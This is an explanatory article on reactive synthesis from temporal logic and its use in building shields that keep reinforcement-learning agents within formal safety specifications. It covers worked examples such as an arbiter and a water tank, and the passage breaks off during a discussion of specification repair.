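# Reactive synthesis from temporal logic as a route to provably safe AI behavior

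## How can a controller be built automatically from a description of what it must do?

In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes a controller's requirements in a formal logic, and an algorithm either builds a controller that meets them whatever its surroundings do or proves that none exists. Usually, someone writes the controller first and tests it afterwards, but tests cover only the situations that the testers thought of. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli, one of the founders of the field, wondered why anyone should verify a program after the fact if an algorithm could make it "correct by construction" (Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*). Synthesis is similarly attractive for artificial intelligence because a synthesized component that restricts what a learning system may do, known as a shield, comes with a proof rather than the test record that other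 safeguards have.

The controllers are reactive systems, which continually read inputs and produce outputs. Typical examples are hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers. A reactive system never returns a final answer to check, so its correctness depends on its traces, where a trace is the sequence of inputs and outputs in a run. A specification is a formula or automaton that defines which traces are allowed.

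### Stating what must hold over time

The standard language for specifications is linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its formulas start from plain propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "client 1 is requesting", and combine them with "not", "and" and "or". Temporal operators then connect one step with later ones:

- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.
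- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.

The operators can be nested. G F p means that p holds infinitely often, and F G p means that p holds forever from some point on.

Many specifications combine safety and liveness properties. A safety property is a requirement whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. If two trains must never collide, for example, a collision violates the requirement no matter what happens later. A liveness property, such as "the train eventually arrives", can't be shown to be violated in finitely many steps, because the train could still arrive after any finite wait.

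Learning systems come from a different tradition, which models the environment as a Markov decision process, where an action taken in a state leads to next states with given probabilities and earns a reward. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries out actions, usually without knowing these probabilities, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to increase the expected total reward. A rule with a high average reward may still lead to disaster once in ten thousand runs. Classical synthesis ignores probabilities and requires correctness on every trace the environment can produce.

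### From Church's problem to Pnueli and Rosner

The question is older than temporal logic. Church (1960) raised it in *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis*, a paper from a 1957 summer institute on logic, and returned to it in 1962. Some later accounts, including Pnueli's, date the problem to 1965. The task was to take a requirement on a circuit and find "recursion equivalences representing a circuit" that meets it, or to show that none exists. Drucker and Rabinovich (2025), who quote this wording in *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems*, point out that Church did not limit the question to machines with finitely many states. The first solution introduced that restriction, and most of the field has kept it.

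The problem is hard because the device must commit to each output before it sees the next input. Piterman (2022), in *Reactive Synthesis*, gives the example of a specification that requires the first output to be 1 exactly when the input is 1 at some point, now or in the future. A correct output exists for every input sequence, but no device can always produce it, because it would have to know future inputs. A specification is realizable if some system can satisfy it whatever inputs arrive, so this one is unrealizable.

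In 1969, Büchi and Landweber solved the problem by treating it as an infinite game between the system and its environment. Rabin, in the same year, represented a controller as an infinite tree that branches on the possible inputs and is labeled with the chosen outputs, then asked whether a suitable automaton accepts any such tree. Both solutions showed that an algorithm exists, but neither gave a practical one. Their specifications were formulas of monadic second-order logic, which quantifies over sets of time steps, and the complexity of translating such formulas into automata can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. According to Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Larry Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis described efforts to find an efficient algorithm as "foredoomed".

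Pnueli's introduction of LTL in 1977 offered a more tractable language. In the early 1980s, the first attempts to synthesize programs from temporal logic checked whether the formula was satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace makes it true, and read a program off the satisfying model. A trace contains inputs as well as outputs, so a program built this way works only if the environment cooperates by supplying the inputs in that trace. In *Synthesis with Incomplete Information*, Kupferman and Vardi give the example of a scheduler for a printer with two users, which must never print two jobs at once and must eventually print every job. A trace on which nobody ever sends a job satisfies the formula, but it doesn't help a scheduler whose users do send jobs. Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, instead required the program to satisfy the formula against every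 input sequence.

### An arbiter with two clients

An arbiter is a circuit that shares one resource, say a communication bus, between clients. At each step it reads the request signals r1 and r2 and then sets the grant signals g1 and g2. Two rules seem to capture its job:

1. Never grant both: G ¬(g1 ∧ g2).
2. Every request eventually gets a grant: G (r1 → F g1) and G (r2 → F g2).

These rules are realizable, and the simplest solution is for the arbiter to ignore its inputs and alternate grants between client 1 and client 2 forever. Finkbeiner draws a five-state machine that responds to the requests, then notes that blind alternation satisfies the same specification. The algorithm works only from the formula, so it cannot take into account anything the engineer meant but did not specify. Walukiewicz, in *Synthesis with finite automata*, warns more generally that inaccurate specifications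 tend to produce "strange" solutions.

Suppose the engineer objects to wasted grants and adds a third rule:

3. Grant only a client that is requesting now: G (g1 → r1) and G (g2 → r2).

The specification is now unrealizable. If both clients request at the first step and never again, rule 1 allows at most one grant at that step, so at least one client is not granted. Rule 3 forbids granting that client later, since it is no longer requesting, so rule 2 is broken. Even a controller that knew every future request would fail, because no output sequence is correct for this input. A satisfiability check would not have detected the problem, because the formula is still satisfied by a trace with no requests and no grants.

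We can repair the specification by assuming that each client keeps requesting until the arbiter grants its request. For client 1, this is G ((r1 ∧ ¬g1) → X r1). Piterman uses the same assumption in his lectures. The specification is now an implication from the assumption to the three rules, and it is realizable again. If one client is requesting, the arbiter grants its request. If both are, it grants the one that did not receive the most recent grant. A client passed over at one step is still requesting at the next and receives the grant then, so no client waits longer than one step. The arbiter needs only one bit of memory, to record which client it granted last.

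Pnueli's version of the arbiter fails for a different reason. Each client controls when it releases the resource, so one client can hold it forever and starve the other, and the synthesis algorithm finds the specification unrealizable. Adding the assumption that clients eventually release the resource makes the specification realizable. An unrealizable result therefore often reveals an assumption that the engineer made but did not write down.

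### From formula to machine

The general method follows the arbiter reasoning mechanically.

Synthesis begins by translating the formula into an automaton that reads traces. For G (r → F g), which requires every request to be eventually granted, the automaton needs only two states, "nothing owed" and "grant owed". A request that is not granted in the same step moves it to "grant owed", and a grant moves it back. The automaton accepts a trace if it visits "nothing owed" infinitely often, a rule called the Büchi condition. For an arbitrary LTL formula, each state records the subformulas that must still come true on the rest of the trace.

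The resulting automaton is generally nondeterministic, so it may have several possible moves for the same letter, and it accepts if some sequence of choices succeeds. This causes a problem for synthesis. For example, a nondeterministic automaton can recognize the property "only finitely many requests" by guessing when the last request has occurred, but in a game the environment could wait for the guess and then send another request. The next step therefore makes the automaton deterministic, with exactly one move for each letter. This requires a more complicated acceptance rule, such as a parity condition. Under a parity condition, each state carries a number, and the automaton accepts if the largest number that recurs infinitely often is even.

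The deterministic automaton then defines a two-player game. In each round, the environment picks an input, the system picks an output, and the automaton moves to its next state. The system wins a play if the automaton accepts the resulting trace. Solving the game means finding the winning region, the set of states from which the system can satisfy the specification whatever the environment does. If the initial state is in this region, the specification is realizable. In a parity game, a winning strategy doesn't need to depend on how the play reached the current state, so it can be a table that maps each state and input to an output. This table and the automaton's transitions together form the controller, which is a finite-state machine.

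For safety properties the game has an especially simple solution. Let S be the set of safe states, and let δ(s, x, y) be the state that follows s after input x and output y. Compute

W₀ = S

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : for every input x there is an output y with δ(s, x, y) in Wₖ }

and stop when a round deletes nothing. In words: start from the safe states and repeatedly delete those where some input leaves no output that stays inside the set. The process ends because there are only finitely many states to delete, and what remains, called a fixpoint, is the winning region. From a remaining state the system always has an output that keeps it inside. From a deleted state the environment has an input after which every output leads to a state deleted earlier, or out of S at once, so it can force a violation in finitely many steps.

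As an example of the deletions, suppose the arbiter's specification replaces "eventually" with a deadline, so that every request must be granted at the same step or the next one. The state records which clients have a request left over from the previous step, so with two clients the safe states are "none", "client 1", "client 2" and "both". The first round deletes "both", because two grants are due at once and the arbiter may give only one. The second round deletes nothing, because from each remaining state the arbiter can serve any leftover request and leave at most one new request waiting, so the winning region has three states. If both clients request when neither has a leftover request, an arbiter that grants nobody has not yet broken a rule, but it has moved to "both" and can no longer avoid breaking one. The fixpoint excludes that move one step before a rule is broken. With three clients,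 the first round deletes every state with two or more leftover requests. The second deletes all the others, because three simultaneous requests always leave at least two waiting, so the specification is unrealizable.

### The cost, and a cheaper form of specification

A safety game can be solved in time proportional to the size of its game graph, but the graph can be very large. An LTL formula of length n can require a nondeterministic automaton with about 2ⁿ states, because each state is a set of subformulas. Making that automaton deterministic causes a second exponential increase, because the new automaton has to track every move the old one might have made. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, a formula of length 5 gives 32 states in the first automaton and 2³², about 4 billion, in the second. A formula of length 10 gives 1,024 and 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

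These are worst cases, but no algorithm can avoid them altogether. Pnueli and Rosner's problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that it can be solved in time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and that every other problem solvable within such a bound can be efficiently translated into it, so it is as hard as any of them. LTL satisfiability is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and is widely believed to be far easier. Synthesis is harder because the controller must satisfy the formula against a hostile environment, whereas satisfiability assumes a cooperative one.

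Synthesis is hard partly because the program it must produce can be very large. For some specifications, every correct program is at least doubly exponentially larger than the formula, a result that *Synthesis of Trigger Properties* credits to Rosner's work of 1992. *Safraless Compositional Synthesis* uses this result to argue that the usual comparison with verification is misleading. Verification seems much easier because its complexity is measured against the size of the program as well as the specification, and the program may be enormous. This is a fair correction, but building such a large program remains just as difficult.

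The more useful reply was to restrict the language. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, with Pnueli among them, worked with a form called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1:

(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₙ)

Each p is an assumption about the environment and each q a guarantee by the system, and none contains a temporal operator of its own. If every assumption holds infinitely often, every guarantee must too. Initial conditions and step-by-step safety rules for both sides are encoded in the game board. To express a requirement like "every request eventually gets a grant", the engineer adds the two-state automaton described earlier and requires that "nothing owed" recur infinitely often. Because the engineer writes deterministic automata directly, the two computationally demanding translations are unnecessary.

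The winning strategy cycles through the guarantees. It heads for a state where q₁ holds, then for one where q₂ holds, and so on, starting again after qₙ. It can get stuck only in a region where some assumption stays false forever, and the implication is true there anyway. Finding the strategy takes on the order of m·n·N² symbolic steps, where N is the number of states. Each symbolic step takes a whole set of states and computes all the states from which the system can force play into that set.

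A quantity quadratic in N can still be large, because N grows exponentially with the number of variables, and twenty Boolean signals give about a million states. Bloem and colleagues concede that combining many small automata can also blow up the state space, and some LTL properties do not fit the form. They defend the form on the empirical grounds that engineers' requirements usually divide naturally into simple assumptions and guarantees. As evidence, they synthesized a buffer design from IBM and an arbiter for one of the AMBA buses, an industrial standard for communication between the parts of a chip. Earlier work had handled only toy examples such as traffic lights and lift controllers. They describe the arbiter as modest in size, and it remains a good indication that the method suits components with a clear interface and a few pages of rules.

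### Several controllers with different information

Everything so far concerns one controller that sees all the inputs. If it sees only some of them, synthesis from LTL is still 2EXPTIME-complete, but fewer specifications are realizable. Kupferman and Vardi extend their printer example with a rule that the scheduler must never print a paper from the first user that contains a bug. The scheduler cannot detect bugs, so it can comply only by refusing all of that user's jobs, which conflicts with the rule that every job eventually gets printed.

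Synthesis is undecidable in general when multiple controllers receive different inputs. In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) proved that no algorithm can take an arbitrary arrangement of processes and an arbitrary specification and always determine correctly whether suitable programs exist. The problem is already undecidable for two processes that each have a private input.

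Walukiewicz's proof encodes the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program ever stops. Turing showed that no algorithm can answer this for every program. In the proof, each of two processes waits for its own start signal and then prints a snapshot of an idealized computer at one moment of its run. A process that starts without delay must print the initial snapshot. If both start together, their snapshots must be identical, and if the second starts one step after the first, it must print the snapshot that comes right after the first one's. Neither process can see when the other started, so what it prints can depend only on its own delay. The rules therefore force a process with a delay of i steps to print the i-th snapshot of the real run, for every i. Suitable processes exist exactly when the run never ends, so an algorithm for distributed synthesis would solve the halting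 problem.

The difficulty comes from what Finkbeiner calls an information fork, where two processes each receive information from the environment that the other cannot fully deduce. Without a fork, the problem is decidable. A pipeline, where each process reads only the output of the one before it, has no fork, but the computation required still grows beyond any fixed tower of exponentials as the pipeline gets longer. If two processes share no channels and have separate requirements, the task splits into two ordinary synthesis problems. A designer who needs several controllers to meet a joint requirement can also give them all the same information, so that they act as one controller running in several places, or search only for programs below a fixed size. That search always ends, but if it finds nothing, a larger solution may still exist.

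## How does a synthesized shield keep a learning agent safe?

In shielding, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can, while a shield synthesized before training prevents it from breaking a safety specification. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shielding for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In their example of a self-driving car, engineers can state in temporal logic that the car must keep to its lane, stop at red lights and obey the speed limit. Passengers' preferences, such as how smoothly they like to be driven, are harder to formalize, but the car can learn them from rewards.

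A shield enforces the specification from the first step of training. The usual alternative is to penalize unsafe actions, but an agent has to take an unsafe action before it can learn from the penalty, and even a large penalty doesn't guarantee that it will stop.

Shielding came from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues wanted to guarantee a few critical properties of circuits that were too complex to verify, or that came from another company without their source code. Synthesizing a whole circuit requires a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the circuit itself, but synthesizing a shield requires only the critical properties. The shield reads the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would violate one of those properties.

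Bloem and colleagues use the example of a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may pass from one road to the other only after both have had red. A shield that always showed red would satisfy all three rules but make the crossing useless. They therefore also required minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes an output only when necessary and as little as possible. After a correction, their shield can't determine which of the allowed outputs the circuit should have given, so it tracks every possibility. A shield for a learning agent doesn't have this problem, because it can track the actions the agent actually carries out.

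### Building the shield

The construction starts from two automata. One represents the safety specification and enters an error state as soon as a run violates it. The other is the abstraction, a simplified finite model that must allow everything the real environment can do. The abstraction contains no probabilities or rewards and can leave out everything irrelevant to safety. It describes the environment through labels, such as the water level in a tank, rounded down to the nearest liter, and specifies which labels can follow each action.

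The algorithm combines the automata into a product game, in which each state pairs a specification state with an abstraction state. The environment's moves are labels, and the system's moves are actions. The system loses if the specification automaton reaches its error state. It wins if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction.

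Next, the algorithm computes the winning region W by repeatedly deleting losing states, as in the safety games described earlier. If δ(g, l, a) is the game state that follows g after label l and action a, the shield allows these actions:

allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) is in W }

This rule blocks an action well before any violation occurs. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. A monitor that checked only whether the next step goes over the edge would react too late.

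The amount of computation needed to build the shield depends on the specification and the abstraction, but not on the learning algorithm. The shield takes only labels and actions as input, so the agent can be a neural network even if nobody understands how it works.

### A water tank with a hundred liters

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot water tank. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 liters. Water flows in at 1 to 2 liters per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed, and it flows out at 0 to 1 liter per second in both cases. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

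The level therefore changes by between 0 and +2 liters per second when the valve is open, and by between −1 and 0 when it is closed. The shield has to account for the worst case in each direction.

Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 liters. From 94 liters, the level could reach 100, so the tank could overflow. From 93, it could reach only 99, and the agent could then close the valve to stop the level from rising. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 liters.

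Closing the valve stops the inflow for at least three seconds, during which the tank can lose up to 3 liters. If the tank holds 3 liters, it could run empty. If it holds 4, at least 1 liter would remain when the agent could reopen the valve, and the level can't fall while the valve is open. The shield therefore forbids closing the valve at 3 liters and keeps it open until the level reaches 4. Closing it at 3 liters might not empty the tank if little water flowed out, but the shield must block any closing that could.

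The algorithm finds both limits without anyone doing this arithmetic. The specification automaton has six ordinary states, which record whether the valve has been open or closed for one second, two seconds, or three or more. The abstraction has 100 states, one for each whole number of liters from 0 to 99. Their product has 600 states, and adding one error state and one state for behavior outside the abstraction makes 602. Most are winning. Between 4 and 93 liters, an agent that has kept the current setting for three seconds may open or close the valve.

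A much smaller tank could make the specification unrealizable, so that no shield exists. With a capacity of 7 liters, opening the valve even at 1 liter could raise the level to 7, but never opening it lets the tank run dry.

### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

At every step, a preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield acts after the agent has chosen, replacing the action with a safe one if it is unsafe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that engineers can convert a preemptive shield into a post-posed one by adding a safe replacement for each disallowed action.

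According to the review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, preemptive shields are easy to add to learning algorithms that already accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several popular ones do. They also leave the final choice to the agent. Post-posed shields are easier to add to other algorithms, and they work with an already trained agent, which needs no information about the shield. However, overwriting the agent's choices can slow its exploration and make it harder for the agent to learn which action earned which reward.

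Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this interference by letting the agent submit a ranked list of actions instead of a single action. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action and substitutes another safe action only if every action on the list is unsafe. The agent can then learn about several actions in one step. If it ranks three actions and all are unsafe, for example, it can update its estimates for those three and for the replacement.

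When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the agent learns from the reward of the action it carried out. It could treat the action that it originally proposed in two ways:

- It can record a punishment for the unsafe proposal. The agent then learns to avoid such proposals without ever causing a violation, but nothing guarantees that its final policy contains none.
- It can credit the unsafe proposal with the reward that the replacement earned. The agent then has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, and they may become part of its best policy.

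Suppose the agent controlling the water tank proposes opening the valve at 95 liters and the shield keeps it closed. If the agent credits its proposal with the resulting reward, it rates "open" and "closed" equally at that level. Without the shield, it might open the valve and flood the room. The shield must therefore stay on after training, however the agent learns from its unsafe proposals.

Later experiments support this advice. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents in various configurations, with and without safety filters similar to post-posed shields. They evaluated the agents with the filter on and off, and concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk that the agent will depend on it.

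The evidence on penalizing an agent for actions the shield replaces is mixed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared the options on a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. Penalizing replaced actions gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. In one of the 2018 grid worlds, however, penalized agents settled on a suboptimal path. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty may need careful tuning in other environments or fail altogether.

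### Correctness and minimal interference

The correctness proof follows from the definition of the winning region. The game starts inside it, the shield always has at least one action to allow, and every allowed action leads to another winning state. The agent therefore cannot violate the specification unless the environment first departs from the abstraction. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so it covers an untrained agent acting at random as well as an expert one.

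A shield could keep an agent safe by blocking far too much, so Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference. The shield is built to block an action only if the action leads to a state from which the environment can force a violation in finitely many steps, using only moves that the abstraction allows. An environment that picks at random among all the allowed moves, each with positive probability, is consistent with everything observed so far. If the agent took the blocked action in that environment, the random moves could match the ones that force a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. A shield that must be correct for every environment that fits the abstraction therefore has to block the action.

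The shield's interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction, though. If the water tank's outflow never exceeded half a liter per second, closing the valve at 3 liters would be harmless, since at least 1.5 liters would remain. A shield built from the original abstraction would still forbid closing it.

### Why the agent can still learn

Many reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in any Markov decision process, given enough experience. Alshiekh and colleagues show that this guarantee still holds when a shield changes what the agent's choices do, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. Each of its states pairs an environment state with a shield state.

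One of the argument's two conditions is that the agent can see the shield's state as well as the environment's. Suppose the water level is 50 liters, the valve is open, and the agent proposes to close it. If the valve opened one second ago, the shield keeps it open, but if it opened three seconds ago, the shield lets it close. An agent that saw only the water level would find that the same action in the same state had different effects depending on the past, which a Markov decision process doesn't allow. For simple specifications, the agent can sometimes work out everything relevant from the environment's state alone.

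The shield must also choose replacements by a fixed rule. The rule may be random and may depend on the current state and the agent's ranking, but its probabilities must not change over time. Otherwise, the agent would have to learn the effect of an unsafe proposal while that effect was changing. However, *RECREG* (2026) proves that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state, can converge even if the shield changes during training. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

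An agent that converges under a shield reaches the best policy that the shield permits, which may earn less reward than the best policy without one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated delivery drone that flies between buildings in the wind. Under a shield that tolerated no risk of a crash, the drone learned the longest route and earned less reward than under shields that accepted a small risk. The theorem also doesn't guarantee convergence if the learning algorithm has no such guarantee on its own. Deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates in Q-learning with a neural network, generally don't have one.

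### The experiments of 2018

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task, using an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | Learning algorithm | Time to synthesize the shield | Safety violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grid worlds | Q-learning | 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds | Only without a shield | Faster learning with a shield in the smaller world |
| Car | Deep Q-network | 2 seconds | Crashes to the end without a shield, none with one | Faster learning with a shield |
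| Seaquest, an Atari game | Deep Q-network | Not reported | None with a shield | About the same with and without a shield |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a close relative | Under 1 second | No count reported | Optimal policy either way, much sooner with a shield |

In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit colored regions in a set order without hitting walls. The smaller world also had bombs, where the robot could stay for at most two consecutive steps, and the larger had a moving opponent to avoid. In the smaller world, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for violations never reached the maximum reward, but the shielded agent and an unshielded agent with an ordinary penalty both did. In the larger world, only a shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the optimal path.

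The car had to drive clockwise around a block. Its shield was told only on which sides of the car a wall was less than 60 pixels away. This was enough to prevent every crash, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training even though its reward had risen. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from a more recent experiment, in which an unshielded agent in a small world with lava reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety requirement throughout training.

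Shielded agents commit no violations, as expected from the proof, but only experiments support the claim that shields speed up learning. Alshiekh and colleagues don't report how many training runs their curves represent, and chance can make a single run look much better or worse than usual. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate other studies of safe reinforcement learning, they found comparisons biased toward the safe methods, and almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected the bias. Krasowski and colleagues used ten seeds per algorithm and found that provably safe agents learned about as fast as unshielded ones or faster. A speedup is plausible because a shielded agent has fewer actions to explore, but engineers shouldn't count on one for every task.

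In Seaquest, the most complex of the four tasks, the agent steers a submarine that collects divers and avoids or destroys other objects. The specification required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, and forbade it to surface when it had plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The agent saw only the screen images, but the shield read its inputs, including depth, oxygen and the number of divers, directly from the simulator's internal state. The experiment therefore shows that a shield can correct a neural network that plays from images, but not that the shield itself could work from images. The conference version by Alshiekh and colleagues replaces Seaquest with a small game modeled on Pac-Man. Synthesis for that game took less than 7 seconds, and the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode.

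Later work on Atari games also relied on the simulator. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and found that the best agents then available violated most of them. Their shield uses the game's emulator to explore what could happen a limited number of steps ahead. It made the agents safer overall, but a robot in the physical world has no such emulator.

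## What does the guarantee depend on, and can it be extended?

A shielded agent cannot violate its specification as long as the real environment stays within the abstraction and the shield's inputs are correct. If either condition fails, the proof is still valid for the model but no longer covers the real system. The water tank's shield, for example, permits opening the valve at up to 93 liters. If someone installs a wider pipe that delivers 3 liters per second, three seconds of inflow can add 9 liters, and the tank can overflow from 91. If instead the level sensor reads 5 liters too low, the shield permits opening the valve at a true level of 98, and the tank can also overflow.

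### When the model is wrong

In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, every action counts as winning once the environment does something the abstraction rules out, so the shield allows them all. If a leak drains 3 liters from the tank in one second, when the abstraction allows at most 1, the shield stops intervening just when it is most needed. An engineer could add a fallback, such as an emergency shutdown, but the synthesis proof wouldn't cover it.

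Even a model that is rarely wrong gives only a weak guarantee over a long run. Suppose a policy provably satisfies the specification in the model, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far. The model then stays right for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the policy is safe with at least that probability. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001, or one error in 100,000 steps. The bound is pessimistic because many modeling errors are harmless, but an engineer needs to know which ones are harmless to get a better bound.

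One response is to learn the model from data and account for the remaining uncertainty. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a robust Markov decision process, which replaces each set of transition probabilities with a range of possibilities. The shield must keep the probability of satisfying an LTL formula above a threshold for every possibility in the range. With high confidence, the guarantee then holds in the true environment, even during learning. As the learned model improves, the shield can restrict the agent less. However, the ranges might not contain the true probabilities, and even if they do, the agent might still violate the formula. The guarantee also assumes that the true environment is a Markov decision process with fixed transition probabilities.

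### Bounding risk instead of excluding it

In some environments, every action carries some risk, so a shield that insists on certainty can't exist. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced certainty with a limit on risk. They define risk(s, a) as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. With a parameter δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows these actions:

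allowed(s) = { a : δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s }

At δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows every action. At δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, so the limit is 0.2% if the safest action has a risk of 0.1%, and 80% if that risk is 40%.

This rule always leaves at least one action allowed, but it doesn't bound the total risk. The calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, whereas a learning agent may take one permitted risk after another. An agent that takes an independent 1% risk 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one violation. Jansen and colleagues note that a fixed limit, calculated for the worst later choices, would give a real guarantee. But it could leave some states with no allowed action.

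A shield tested on Pac-Man used a model of the ghosts' behavior learned from observation. Leaving out the dots and rewards reduced the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The shield looked only ten steps ahead, partly because modeling errors accumulate over longer periods. Even so, building it for the largest maze took about six hours on one processor core. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games won from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four it stayed at zero, because ten steps were too few to prevent the ghosts from surrounding the player.

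The more recent tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* sets a fixed limit on each action's risk, which is again calculated by assuming the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. When no action meets the limit, the shield allows the least risky ones. In an environment with slippery tiles beside lava, agents with limits of 1% and 0.1% still had a few violations.

### When no action is safe

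A shield synthesized from a finite game always leaves at least one action allowed. Robots, however, have continuous positions and speeds. A shield for a robot can check each proposed action against a set of rules while the robot is running and search for a replacement if the action breaks one. In some states the rules may conflict and leave no replacement, and stopping the robot isn't always safe.

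Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield proper if it can return an action that satisfies the specification for every observation and every state of its own memory. They check this before deployment, using an extension of LTL whose formulas can compare real numbers. No algorithm can decide realizability for all such formulas, so they restrict the rules to those where the current state and action determine every future value that matters. For example, a rule about the robot's next position becomes a rule about its current position plus its movement. With this restriction, the check always terminates.

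The experiments used a simulated robot that had to reach a target without a map, using laser distance readings in 23 directions. One set of rules prevented collisions. Another forbade the robot to repeat an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. In one configuration, the shield found a safe action at every step of 500 test episodes, but the check proved that it could still encounter a situation with no safe action. The check also covers states that a shielded robot could never reach, so it may reject a shield that would work. Finding a replacement action quickly enough for real-time use remains an open problem.

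A proper shield still depends on its sensors. Kim and colleagues made a trained agent dangerous by withholding its laser readings, and it crashed in 78% of episodes. The full shield, which still had the readings, reduced the crash rate to 1%. They attribute the remaining crashes to the limited number of laser directions.

If the realizability check fails, the designer has to find out why. The environment's full winning strategy would answer the question, but it can be a huge automaton. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for the shortest sequence of environment moves that forces a violation. In one of their examples, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the system responds with an integer y, under two rules:

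- If x is less than 2, the next y must be greater than 1.
- If x is at least 2, the current y must be less than x.

The environment can play 1 and then 2. At the second step, y must be greater than 1 and less than 2, which is impossible for an integer.

The algorithm writes out the specification for one step, then two, and so on, and uses a solver to check whether the environment can force a violation within that many steps. The simplest explanations are fixed sequences of environment moves that force a violation whatever the system does. Some unrealizable specifications have no such sequence, so the algorithm can also search for strategies that respond to the system's moves. That search eventually succeeds for every unrealizable safety specification, but it is much slower. On industrial benchmarks, the faster of two methods searched for fixed sequences of up to 100 steps in 8 to 14 seconds,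 plus a few seconds of preparation. Searching for responsive strategies of 10 steps took 6 to 90 minutes.

Rodríguez and colleagues apply this to a drone that must avoid obstacles in the wind. In one explanation, the wind is so strong that the drone collides whatever it does. In another, the wind reverses direction from one step to the next, which they consider unrealistic. The designer can make a shield possible by adding an assumption to the specification that such winds don't occur. If they do occur, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

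### Safe but stuck

A shield can also prevent every accident and still stop the agent from completing its task. When Kim and colleagues gave their dangerous agent a shield with only the collision rules, it stopped crashing but reached the target in only 40% of episodes. In most of the others, it moved back and forth until time ran out. Adding the rule against repetition raised the success rate to 47%, and choosing the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed raised it to 69%.

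A safety specification doesn't require a robot to complete its task, so a shield that enforces only safety can leave the task unfinished forever without violating the specification. It won't stop the robot from entering a room where it will always be safe but can't get out. It may also block the only route to the target at every step because an obstacle could always appear there.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) builds a shield from a GR(1) specification that includes recurring goals. The shield keeps the agent in the winning region of the whole specification, so it blocks any action that would make a goal impossible to guarantee. It doesn't force the agent to pursue the goal, though, so the agent could postpone it forever. A designer could set a deadline, which turns the goal into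 a safety property, but a strict deadline may be unrealizable.

### Repairing the specification

The same shield can adapt when one of its assumptions fails. Georgescu and colleagues use the example of a mine pump that must run after high water to prevent flooding, but must stay off after methane appears to prevent an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict and the shield has no valid action.

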